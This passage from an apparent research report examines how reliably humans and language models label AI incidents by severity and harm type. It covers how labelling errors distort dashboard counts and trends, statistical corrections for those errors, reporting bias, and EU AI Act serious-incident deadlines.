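Rao and colleagues tested this method on short descriptions of risks, which are probably easier to classify than incidents. It matched human labels for 84 per cent of 50 risks that software developers had described, and 83 per cent of the manual labels in the MIT AI Risk Repository. They argue that many of the mismatches were not errors, because the categories overlap. For example, the repository lists the ability of anonymous people to amass resources online under AI system safety, while the model put it under malicious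 actors. When they reviewed the labels in their own catalogue, they considered fewer than 1 per cent wrong. Approving existing labels is an easier test, which probably explains part of the difference.

Taking a majority vote across several runs of a model removes some random mistakes, but it makes systematic ones more stable. Suppose there are two possible labels and each run is independent. If the model labels an incident correctly in 70 per cent of runs, the majority of three runs will be right 78 per cent of the time. If it labels another incident correctly in 40 per cent of runs, because it tends to misread that kind of case, the majority will be right 35 per cent of the time. With many more runs, the majority label for the second incident will be wrong almost every time.

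In the MIT pilot, self-consistency averaged over the five taxonomies ranged from 69 per cent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Opus 4.6. Yet Haiku 4.5, not Opus 4.6, was among the three models that most clearly beat the human baseline for severity. Haiku may have been more consistent on severity than on the other taxonomies, but the results show why self-consistency should be kept separate from performance against the human baseline. A program that gave every incident a 1 for direct financial harm would be perfectly self-consistent and would match the tracker's label for 78 per cent of the incidents that Giudici and colleagues analysed, but it would miss every serious loss.

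Voting among different models can help when they make different mistakes, but it helps little when they all get a category wrong in the same way. Lambros and Wilson used a vote among models from three companies, and its precision for vector and embedding weaknesses was 13 per cent.

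## Attempts to raise agreement

Researchers have tried to make labellers agree more by rewriting codebooks, replacing scores with simpler questions or rankings, recording doubt, and adding labellers. They have seldom measured agreement before and after a change, so most of the evidence that these methods work is indirect.

### Revising the codebook

AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents involving AI, algorithms and automation, measured agreement while writing its taxonomy of harms. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers from several countries and professions annotated incidents, compared their answers and adjusted the definitions week after week. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, they produced over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents.

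The group's software calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident. It presumably treated each possible harm as a separate item, because alpha for a single judgement is 0 unless everyone agrees. The group measured progress by average alpha, which it expected to rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improved, but it does not appear to have published the values. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) analysed 816 of the annotations and did not report alpha either. The raw data identify the annotator and the incident, so someone with access could check whether agreement rose.

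A rise in agreement would not prove that the definitions had improved. The volunteers picked some incidents at random and others because they were clearly different, so some rounds may have been easier than others. They also learned from their discussions. If two coders disagree on 12 of 40 incidents, write a rule to settle each dispute and then code the same incidents again, they may agree on all 40. But if only four of the 12 rules cover disputes that will recur, agreement on new incidents will rise only from 70 to about 80 per cent.

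After a codebook is revised, agreement has to be measured again on new incidents, with coders who took no part in the revision. The original coders know conventions they never wrote down, and the codebook has to work for people who don't know them. Ideally, one group of new coders would use the old codebook and another group would use the revised one on the same incidents. AIAAIC had not tested its taxonomy outside the working group when Abercrombie and colleagues described it.

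Bieringer and colleagues came a little closer to this test with their taxonomy of AI security incidents. Two of them coded 16 incidents, the team revised the taxonomy, and three of them then tagged five incidents, with an average agreement of 0.71. That figure shows how well the taxonomy's own developers agreed after the revision, but not how much the revision helped. The three disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third.

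Revision takes a lot of work. AIAAIC's taxonomy took hundreds of hours, and Abercrombie and colleagues doubt that this is sustainable. CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, after applying its harm taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents. Each revision also makes old labels harder to compare with new ones unless someone relabels the old incidents. Written rules help only people who read them, and about 30 per cent of the CVSS users surveyed had never done so.

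A codebook can also make a question easier by narrowing what labelers must decide. Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not judge whether every factual claim is true. Two editors can agree that a newspaper alleged harm even if they disagree about whether it happened. But a count of these entries may include false allegations.

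### Replacing a score with a decision tree

In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) as an alternative to CVSS for software flaws, intended to avoid some of CVSS's problems. An analyst follows a decision tree, answering a few questions in order, to reach a priority for action instead of a numerical score.

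CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, reports an early test of agreement in *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*. Six analysts judged nine flaws twice, once as the software's supplier and once as an organisation using it (the deployer). They all received the same facts about each flaw, because in informal trials they had often disagreed about the situation itself. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that treats the answers as unordered categories, and the largest gap between any two analysts' answers on the same flaw.

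| Judgement | Possible answers | Fleiss' kappa | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether attackers are exploiting the flaw | 3 | 0.81 | 1 step of 2 |
| Technical impact | 2 | 0.68 | 1 step of 1 |
| Exposure of the affected system | 3 | 0.48 | 1 step of 2 |
| Value of the product to its supplier | 2 | 0.26 | 1 step of 1 |
| Impact on the organisation's mission | 5 | 0.15 | 2 steps of 4 |
| Impact on safety | 5 | 0.12 | 2 steps of 4 |
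| Final priority, supplier | 4 | 0.23 | 1 step of 3 |
| Final priority, deployer | 4 | 0.30 | 2 steps of 3 |

Analysts agreed most about exploitation, probably because they could nearly read the answer from the information sheet. For a flaw in Sitemagic, a program for managing websites, the sheet listed apparent active exploitation and linked to the exploit. To judge the impact on the organisation's mission, by contrast, analysts had to imagine how badly a website failure would hurt a small shop. CERT/CC found that they made very different background assumptions when answering such questions.

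The low kappas for the final priorities make the disagreements look larger than they were. When analysts rated flaws as suppliers, no two were more than one priority step apart on any flaw. CERT/CC also describes treating each route through the decision tree as a separate label, so analysts who reached the same priority by different routes may have counted as disagreeing.

Other features of the test probably raised agreement. Five of the six analysts had designed the system, and the sixth exposed two places where the designers shared an understanding they had not written down. The analysts could also discuss their differences and change their answers before CERT/CC calculated kappa.

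CERT/CC then made about ten changes, including dropping the question about the product's value, clarifying technical impact and adding advice on gathering information about safety and mission. It did not repeat the test, so there is no evidence of how much these changes helped. The analysts did not score the flaws with CVSS, so the test cannot show whether a decision tree produces better agreement than CVSS does.

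Fixed rules can remove judgement from some of the questions. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) derives SSVC answers from existing data. For example, a flaw counts as actively exploited if it is on a US government list of exploited flaws, and an attack on it counts as automatable if the flaw's CVSS answers are Network, Low complexity and no User Interaction. Anyone who applies these rules to the same data will get the same result. But when people disagree about a CVSS answer, as the surveyed professionals did over User Interaction, the rules can turn that into disagreement about the SSVC answer.

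Perfectly consistent rules can also produce a different answer from the one people give. Under the same rules, technical impact is "total" if CVSS rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as High. One flaw in CERT/CC's test lets an attacker shut down a MySQL database server completely, which is a High loss of availability. Its technical impact is therefore "total" under the rules, but the analysts' most common answer was "partial".

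The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes SSVC answers for tens of thousands of flaws. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) explains that CISA answers the questions on exploitation, automation and technical impact but omits the one on mission and wellbeing, because that depends on the organisation. The researchers had to invent three settings to answer it: a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre. Omitting the question makes the public data more consistent, but leaves each organisation to make the hardest judgement itself. Answering the questions by hand also takes too long for organisations with thousands of flaws.

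### Anchoring severity in countable harm

Another remedy is to define severity levels by things that people can count, such as deaths or dollars. The MIT tracker's scale does this for some types of harm. In Mylius's spot-checks, the model and a person differed less often on those types than on harms described only in words. The countable definitions may have helped, but financial loss and discrimination also differ in ways unrelated to the scale. A proper test would have raters score the same harms with and without numerical definitions, but nobody appears to have done this for AI incidents. The two reviewers in the MIT pilot used the scale with numerical definitions, and their agreement was still only 0.31 across all ten types of harm.

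Labellers need figures to apply anchors, and incident reports often don't give them. The Agent Incident Registry has a field for bands of financial loss, but Kumar and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because too few sources reported losses. When a report gives no figure, as with the cost of PocketOS's outage, each labeller has to estimate one.

Bands also hide differences, since losses of $20,000 and $900,000 are both level 2 on the tracker's scale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the scale misses harm that builds up over many events, such as the displacement of workers, because the scale rates one incident at a time.

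### Ranking instead of scoring

Some raters habitually give higher scores than others even when they would rank the items in the same order, as the *DisaBench* annotators did. Asking raters which of two incidents is worse avoids this problem. However, the *DisaBench* rankings came from averages over many prompts, and people may agree less when they compare single incidents.

*The Generation of Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (2021) tested pairwise comparison on the 65 most common combinations of CVSS answers. Participants placed each new combination by comparing it with one already on the list, then moving up or down and comparing again until they found its position. The paper reports "general agreement" among three people, none of them an experienced vulnerability analyst, and uses their results only to show that the method works.

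Experienced people do not always agree on comparisons either. On average, two of the CVSS experts in Mell and colleagues' study disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs. Many of those pairs may have been close in severity, so this does not show that comparisons are less reliable than scores. Testing that would require the same people to use both methods on the same items.

Vei and colleagues also favour ranking. They argue that annotators might agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, without agreeing on how much worse. Their index of harm therefore uses only the order of severity. In their demonstration, however, they chose the order themselves by ranking nine groups of people and organisations that AI might harm, with artists at the bottom and the general public at the top. They gave a type of harm a higher score if it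 mostly affected groups near the top.

The researchers then swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups at random, and the ranking of harm types hardly changed. Small changes in the order therefore matter little, but people might not choose similar orders. When Vei and colleagues allowed any order, the score for political and economic harm could range from 0.13 to 0.86.

Ranking 1,600 incidents by comparing every pair would take almost 1.3 million judgments. Inserting them into the ranking one at a time, as in the CVSS exercise, would take at most about 15,600, and each incident added later would need no more than 11. But with this method, a single mistaken comparison can put an incident in the wrong half of the list.

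A ranking also doesn't show how serious each incident is. The incident in the middle of the list could be trivial or disastrous, so an official deciding whether it meets a reporting threshold would still need an absolute standard. A few reference incidents could mark the threshold, but people would first have to agree on how severe those incidents are.

### Recording doubt

Recording annotators' doubt keeps a disputed label from looking like an established fact, though it may not make them agree. In the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, annotators mark a tag "known" when they are nearly certain that it applies and "potential" when their certainty is above average. Pittaras and McGregor also have annotators link each tag to passages in the reports and explain their choice. Paeth and colleagues note that editors can later upgrade or downgrade a tag.

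These markers can reveal partial agreement. Suppose two annotators both suspect that poor training data caused a failure. Without markers, only the bolder one might add the tag, whereas with markers both might add it as "potential". They could also disagree about which marker to use. Pittaras and McGregor suggested setting a minimum level of agreement for later, research-grade versions of the data, but they did not report how consistently annotators used the markers. Keeping only "known" tags would mean discarding just over half of the tags in the first 41 incidents.

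AIAAIC uses "potential" differently from GMF. Its annotators mark a harm as "actual" if the sources explicitly state that it occurred, and "potential" if the sources suggest it is reasonably likely to occur. A GMF annotator can mark the cause of a confirmed death as "potential", while an AIAAIC annotator would mark the death itself as "actual". Anyone who combines the two datasets should keep these markers separate.

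Doubt markers are useful only if analysts account for the doubt in their results. When Kumar and colleagues excluded every debatable record from the Agent Incident Registry, the share of agent-acted records with real harm fell only from 33 to 32 per cent. This suggests that the debatable records hardly matter, provided they resemble the rest. Resolving them in the most extreme ways gives a range of 27 to 42 per cent, which does not depend on that assumption.

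Annotators can also assign several labels instead of choosing between overlapping categories. AIAAIC's annotators list as many harms as they find, so they can record both damage to one person's health and damage to public health. This avoids some arguments about which category fits best, but annotators can disagree about how many labels to use. The category totals also add up to more than the number of incidents.

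Publishing each labeller's answers separately preserves disagreements. The AI Incident Database does this for one CSET annotator on its *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page. But two labels per incident give only a rough idea of how a larger group would divide. If 70 per cent of all qualified labellers would answer "yes" to a question, two chosen at random will both say "yes" 49 per cent of the time, both say "no" 9 per cent of the time and disagree 42 per cent of the time. A useful distribution and a reliable average both require more labellers.

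### Adding labellers

Averaging several ratings cancels out some of the raters' individual errors. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rating and k is the number of raters. The formula treats each rating as the incident's true severity plus a random error. If r is 0.31, then of every 100 parts of variation in ratings, 31 come from real differences between incidents and 69 come from error. Averaging five independent ratings cuts the variation from error to 69 / 5 = 13.8 parts, so the reliability of the average is 31 / (31 + 13.8), or 0.69.

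The table starts from the 0.31 that the two reviewers reached on severity in the MIT pilot.

| Raters per incident | Predicted reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

Going from one rater to five adds 0.38, while going from nine to 20 adds only 0.10. If Krippendorff's cut-offs are applied to these averages, five raters are enough for tentative conclusions and nine for reliable data.

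This calculation assumes that weighted kappa behaves like a correlation between raters. Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen showed in 1973 that kappa with quadratic weights is nearly equivalent to an intraclass correlation, the kind of reliability measure the formula requires. With other weights, the prediction is rougher. The calculation also assumes that the extra raters are as good as the first two and make independent errors, and that the levels of the scale are evenly spaced, so that ratings can be meaningfully averaged. Labels from unordered categories, such as the cause of a failure, cannot be averaged.

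The starting figure is also uncertain because it comes from only ten incidents. If the true reliability of one rating were 0.15, the combined reliability of nine raters would be only 0.61, but if it were 0.50, four raters would be enough to reach 0.80.

Having nine raters read each of the tracker's roughly 1,600 incidents would take about 14,400 readings, or about 4,800 hours at 20 minutes each. It would take less work to have two people rate every incident and add more raters only where those two disagree, but this would miss incidents that both misjudged in the same way. Averaging the ratings also hides how far the raters disagreed, unless the database publishes the separate ratings.

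Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the raters share. Suppose an incident deserves a 4, but the press reports omit most of the victims, and raters who rely on them score it one level too low on average. With more raters, the average will settle closer to 3. If reports understate some types of harm more than others, the formula will count the resulting differences between incidents as real differences in severity. Predicted reliability may then reach 0.80 or more while the ratings remain wrong. Better evidence about the victims might correct them.

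## What labelling error does to counts, trends and rankings

People who use an incident dashboard usually see totals and trend lines but not the labels behind them. Labelling mistakes can change the totals a great deal, especially for severe incidents, because there are many more mild incidents that can be mislabelled as severe.

### How errors add up

Suppose a year has 1,000 incidents, of which 50 are truly severe, and a language model labels them with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. The model flags 35 of the 50 severe incidents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 950, or about 47. The dashboard therefore shows about 82 incidents as severe, but only 42 per cent of them are.

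Suppose the next year brings the same number and mix of incidents, but specificity falls to 0.93, perhaps because someone updated the model. The count then rises by 23 per cent. The table compares this false rise with a real one. The counts are averages, so some are not whole numbers.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if specificity slips | Year 2, if severe incidents double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly severe | 50 | 50 | 100 |
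| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Severe incidents flagged | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Other incidents flagged | 47.5 | 66.5 | 45 |
| Count on the dashboard | 82.5 | 101.5 | 115 |
| Change from year 1 | | +23% | +39% |

When the true number of cases doubles, the count rises by only 39 per cent, because the number of false alarms hardly changes. The dashboard can therefore understate a large change in the true number, and it can also show a large change when the labeller has changed only slightly.

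### Correcting the count

If the error rates are known, simple algebra can undo their effect on the total. Let θ be the true share of severe incidents and p the share that the model flags. Then:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

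θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For year 1, this is (0.0825 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0325 / 0.65 = 0.05, or 50 incidents. The correction fixes the total but does not show which flagged incidents are severe. It also requires a labeller that does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the labeller flags severe and mild incidents equally often, the denominator is zero.

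The correction has to use current error rates. With the right specificity for year 2, the formula again gives 50 incidents. With the old specificity, it gives (0.1015 − 0.05) / 0.65, or 79 incidents. The "corrected" trend is then a rise of 58 per cent, a larger error than the false 23 per cent rise in the raw count.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used language models to grade two other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. When Fiedler applied the same error rates to both models, one comparison put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Labelling error rates could also differ between two years of incidents or two types of harm.

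Researchers also have to estimate the error rates from a hand-labelled sample, and these estimates are rough because severe incidents are so rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose experts label a random 200 of the 1,000 incidents and find ten severe ones. The interval for the corrected total then runs from 0 to about 110. Ignoring the model and scaling up the experts' count gives a narrower interval, from about 20 to 80.

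The correction works best when the true share is near half and the model is accurate. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and found none accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. One model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### When there is no agreed truth

Sensitivity and specificity are defined only relative to correct labels. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on those labels or have a set procedure for resolving disagreements. For severity, the choice of procedure can determine which label counts as correct.

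Suppose one expert considers 50 of the 1,000 incidents severe, and a second expert with a lower threshold considers those and another 50 severe. The model flags 35 of the first 50, 20 of the next 50 and about 27 of the remaining 900, or about 82 in total, as before. Against the first expert's labels, the model has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, and the corrected total is 50. Against the second expert's labels, its sensitivity is 0.55 and its specificity 0.97, and the corrected total is 100. The formula reproduces the threshold of whichever expert supplied the reference labels, so it cannot be used to determine which threshold is right.

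Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that the rating form can add bias. If a rater thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable but may choose only one, the recorded answer hides the doubt. In their simulations, forcing a single choice made the property raters were looking for seem rarer than when they could choose every reasonable answer. For 30 per cent of items, collecting only one rating also led to a different decision from the one a large group would have reached. They recommend letting raters mark more than one answer, or adding a clearly defined "maybe".

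### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. It measures how far the model's labels are off on average in a hand-labelled sample, and adjusts the rest accordingly:

estimate = average model label on the other incidents + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

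In the sample of 200, the experts find ten severe incidents and the model flags about 16.5, an overcount of 6.5, or 3.25 percentage points. Subtracting that from the 8.25 per cent the model flags elsewhere gives a corrected rate of 5 per cent.

The estimate is right on average even if the model is biased, but a weak model adds noise. Here the margin of error is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 3.0 using the experts' labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) describes a way to give the model's labels less weight when they are less informative. With a weight of about a third, the margin falls to 2.7 points. About 254 expert labels alone would give the same precision, so the model's 800 labels improve the estimate as much as about 54 more expert labels would.

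The hand-labelled incidents must be a random sample of the incidents being counted. If researchers instead chose 40 severe incidents and 40 others, the model would miss 12 severe ones and wrongly flag two others. The adjustment would then be +12.5 points, raising the estimate for the database to about 208 severe incidents instead of 50. The Rogan-Gladen formula can use a sample chosen this way, because it measures errors on severe and other incidents separately. The model must also be independent of the sample, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes. Researchers who use 200 incidents to improve a prompt therefore need different incidents for the correction.

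These methods do not make model labels safe for every purpose. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of hypotheses. The false positive rate was around 10 per cent with 100 human labels alone, and adding uncorrected model labels raised it to between 30 and 40 per cent. Statistical corrections lowered this rate but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

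Newer models should make fewer mistakes than those earlier models did. But mistakes were most common when an effect was close to the threshold for statistical significance, and a better model would not remove borderline effects. A dashboard user who wants to know whether incidents rose by 10 per cent is often looking at such an effect.

### Which errors cancel

Random errors partly cancel in a total because some raise it and others lower it. If the model's mistakes in the example are independent, the count will usually fall between 68 and 97, within 18 per cent of the average of 82.5. A database with ten times as many incidents would reduce this variation to about 6 per cent, but the average count would still be 65 per cent above the true number.

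False alarms and misses also offset each other, though seldom exactly. In the example, 15 misses offset 15 of the 47.5 false alarms. With these error rates, the two balance only if about 14 per cent of incidents are severe. Charts based on such labels overstate any category rarer than that and understate any that is more common. If 60 per cent of incidents belonged to a category, the dashboard would show 44 per cent.

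Errors are less likely to cancel out at the end of a scale. An incident whose true score is 1, the lowest, can only be scored correctly or too high. Most of the MIT tracker's ratings are 1s, so even careless mistakes with no bias towards high or low scores would tend to raise its averages.

### Fragile and sturdier summaries

Counts of rare, severe cases are the least reliable. Even if the error rates and the number of severe incidents in the example stay the same, the yearly count can easily rise or fall by 25 per cent by chance.

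Small subcategories have the same problem. If 50 of 1,600 incidents belong to a subcategory and a labeller wrongly adds 1 per cent of the others, the subcategory's count rises by about 31 per cent. Merging the subcategory with the categories that labellers confuse it with removes many of those mistakes.

Average severity scores can be misleading even when every label is correct. On the tracker's scale for financial loss, four incidents at level 2 average 2 and have a combined loss of at most $4 million. Three incidents at level 1 and one at level 4 have a lower average, 1.75, but a combined loss of at least $100 million. Showing the number of incidents at each level avoids this problem.

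A change of labeller or codebook can create an apparent trend even when the incidents themselves have not changed. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, a researcher could get a false positive for 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real effect by choosing among the models and a handful of reworded prompts. If relabelling every old incident is too much work, a database's maintainers can have the old and new models label the same year's incidents to measure how much the switch changes the labels.

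Labelling errors often distort counts without changing their rank order, much as the *DisaBench* rankings held despite differences in scoring. Suppose four categories have 400, 200, 100 and 50 incidents out of 1,000. With the example's error rates, the dashboard shows about 310, 180, 115 and 82. The order is still correct, but the largest category appears less than four times the size of the smallest when it is really eight times the size.

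The ranking can be trusted only if error rates are similar across categories or the gaps between counts are large. If specificity for the third category were 0.85, its count would be 205, which would move it above the second. Lambros and Wilson's test showed that the reliability of labels does vary widely between categories.

### Trends on the MIT tracker

MIT's tracker lists several trends and advises readers to treat them as "indicative" until further analysis confirms them. Some are much safer than others.

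It reports that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, after a sharp rise since 2022. Labelling error is unlikely to explain the rise. If the true share had stayed at 10 per cent and the model caught nine in ten such incidents, it would have to mislabel about 46 per cent of all other incidents for the measured share to reach half. It is also easier to establish from a news report what a system generates than how much harm it did.

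The share of intentional incidents rose each year from 2021 to 2025. Five yearly shares that differed only by chance would come out in rising order once in 120 times, so random error is a poor explanation. A steady drift in how the model labels newer reports could still produce the pattern. The tracker also shows rising shares for fraud and for incidents caused by people instead of AI, but a single deepfake scam adds to all three shares, so the three trends are not independent evidence.

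The falling share of incidents due to "lack of capability or robustness" is weaker evidence. This subdomain overlaps with others, as the PocketOS case showed. Its share would also fall if the number of such failures stayed the same while scams increased, so the trend does not show that AI systems have become more reliable.

Claims about severity are even less reliable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative stated in an earlier version of its tracker that incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories "almost doubled from 2023 to 2024". In the example, specificity would have to fall from 0.95 to 0.86 to double the count, so a slight drift in labelling could not double it alone. But the tracker's figure is a count rather than a share, so it would rise if the database simply took in more incidents. It also depends on severity ratings, and reviewers in the MIT pilot agreed only weakly on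 those.

Another early finding was that harm from toxic and malicious content had become more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" classifications each year. That trend depends on where labellers draw the line between severity levels 1 and 2. A labeller who became slightly more willing to call offensive content harmful would produce the same trend even if the content had not changed.

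The tracker's move from 10 to 13 types of harm can also affect its chart of each incident's highest rating for any type. Adding types can raise that maximum but never lower it, so old and new copies of the chart aren't comparable. Comparisons within the current chart are safer because the same scale now covers every incident.

### An index built on ranks

*AI Harmonics*, the index that Vei and colleagues designed to use only the order of severity, still relies on evenly spaced scores. For each type of harm, Vei and colleagues plot the affected groups' cumulative share of annotations against their place in the severity order, and take the area under the curve. With nine groups, the area simplifies to:

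index = (average rank − 0.5) / 9

The average weights each group by its share of the annotations. Political and economic harm has the highest index, 0.85 (an average rank of about 8.2), and financial and business harm has the lowest, 0.51 (about 5.1). The index replaces any severity numbers that a user supplies with the ranks 1 to 9, so moving an annotation from rank 1 to rank 2 counts as much as moving one from rank 8 to rank 9.

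The demonstration ranks harms by who suffered them, regardless of severity. An artist's death would get the lowest rank and a minor nuisance to the general public the highest. Vei and colleagues present this order as an illustration that users can change, so the results are best read as a test of the method rather than a finding about which harms are worst.

When annotations were deleted at random to test the index, the types of harm with the highest and lowest scores kept their places even after 80 per cent had been removed. The result therefore does not depend on a few annotations, but random deletion does not imitate systematic mistakes. If annotators recorded "general public" instead of "business" in a tenth of the annotations on financial harm, its index would rise from 0.51 to about 0.58. Financial harm would then no longer have the lowest score, because autonomy is at 0.53.

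Political and economic harm is more secure in first place. Physical harm scores 0.73 and would catch up only if more than half of its annotations were changed from "vulnerable groups" to "general public".

Vei and colleagues suggest also applying the index to the MIT tracker's severity ratings. With five levels, the index equals the average rating minus 0.5, divided by 5, so it would have the same weaknesses as any other average of those ratings.

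### Reporting bias and growth in use

Even perfect labels would cover only the incidents that reach a database. The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how much of that harm someone reports. If any of these changes, so does the count, and correcting the labels cannot show which of them changed.

Self-driving cars show how growth in use can raise a count even as the rate falls. According to Mengesha and colleagues, US regulators recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a rise of 90 per cent. But the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4. Manufacturers and operators must report these crashes, whereas a news-based database picks up only a share of them. If that share had also doubled, the database's count would have nearly quadrupled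 despite the lower crash rate.

News-based databases favour sudden, dramatic harm to people who can attract attention in English. They are likely to miss a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where most people speak another language. By mid-2026, 123 named contributors had sent the AIID 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so a trend could change because one of them became interested in a new subject. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of the same event can become a separate incident.

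Counting the harm within each incident adds uncertainty. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with US users. The table shows how much the apparent trend depends on what they counted.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Cases of harm that a language model estimated from those incidents | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |
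| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | About 10 times |
| Cases in the OECD's monitor after removing duplicates and general reports | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Harmful conversations, estimated from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Two of the 12 AIID incidents account for nearly all of the rise in estimated cases. One concerns OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other concerns an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Each entry describes a widespread problem rather than a single event. A labeller who excluded them would have estimated far fewer cases from the same database.

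All five measures show an increase, so its direction is much more certain than its size. But the number of conversations in which users sought help with self-harm or suicidal thoughts grew faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated share with a harmful response fell from 60 to 33 per cent.

Mengesha and colleagues' framework treats use and harm per use as separate trends. It classifies a problem as "escalating" if both are rising, "mitigating" if use is rising but harm per use is falling, "concentrating" if use is falling but harm per use is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. Analysts also state how uncertain each estimate is, and a program draws many plausible combinations of values and counts how often each classification results. For the chatbot question, 59 per cent of combinations were classified as mitigating, 10 per cent as escalating and 32 per cent as "unclassifiable".

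When analysts compare two periods using the same method, the direction of a trend is more reliable than its size. The researchers argue that stable biases cancel in such comparisons, which is true if a database misses the same proportion of harm each year, because the proportion drops out of the ratio. But false alarms do not cancel, even when error rates are stable. In the earlier example, the error rates did not change, yet a real doubling appeared as a rise of 39 per cent.

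The "unclassifiable" option is useful because a dashboard otherwise has to show a trend even when the data don't support one. For deepfake investment scams, the model estimated between 23 and 970,166 victims from 21 incidents in 2025. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud gave a steadier figure and rose by about half. But nobody knows how many scam attempts people received, so Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether each attempt had become more or less likely to succeed.

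The researchers also declined to classify wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors. The AIID had six matching incidents in each of 2022 and 2024, but the model's estimate of arrests rose from six to between 15 and 71. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases in each of those years. No national record shows how often state and local police use the technology. The researchers suggest that expert estimates or a legal duty to disclose its use could make the trend clearer.

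## What disagreement means for legal duties and compliance claims

A disputed severity label changes a total on a public dashboard, but under a reporting law it can also determine whether a company has to tell the authorities about an incident, and how soon. Companies also rely on labels when they assure customers and investors that a product has "no critical findings" or that its risks are low.

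### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm. The quoted wording is from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Article 73* page. They run from the day the provider (the company that supplies the system) or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation that uses it) becomes aware of the incident.

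| What the incident led to | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment | 15 days |
| A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is "widespread" |

These deadlines are outer limits, and a provider must report immediately once it has established that the system caused the harm, or that there is a "reasonable likelihood" that it did. For a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. A provider that is short of time can file an incomplete report and finish it later. Near misses do not count, because the definition covers only harm that happened.

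Many terms in the definition are undefined or vague, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, and companies have complained that this makes it hard to design a reporting process. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). For damage to property, the factors in the draft include the significance of the property and the permanence of the damage, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A labeller still has to decide how much weight to give each factor. The final guidance was due to apply from August 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, but the Commission does not appear to have published it.

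### What is in force in December 2026

Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The regulation did not change Article 73's start date, and lawyers could dispute what that means, but providers probably do not have to file reports under Article 73 until the classification rules apply.

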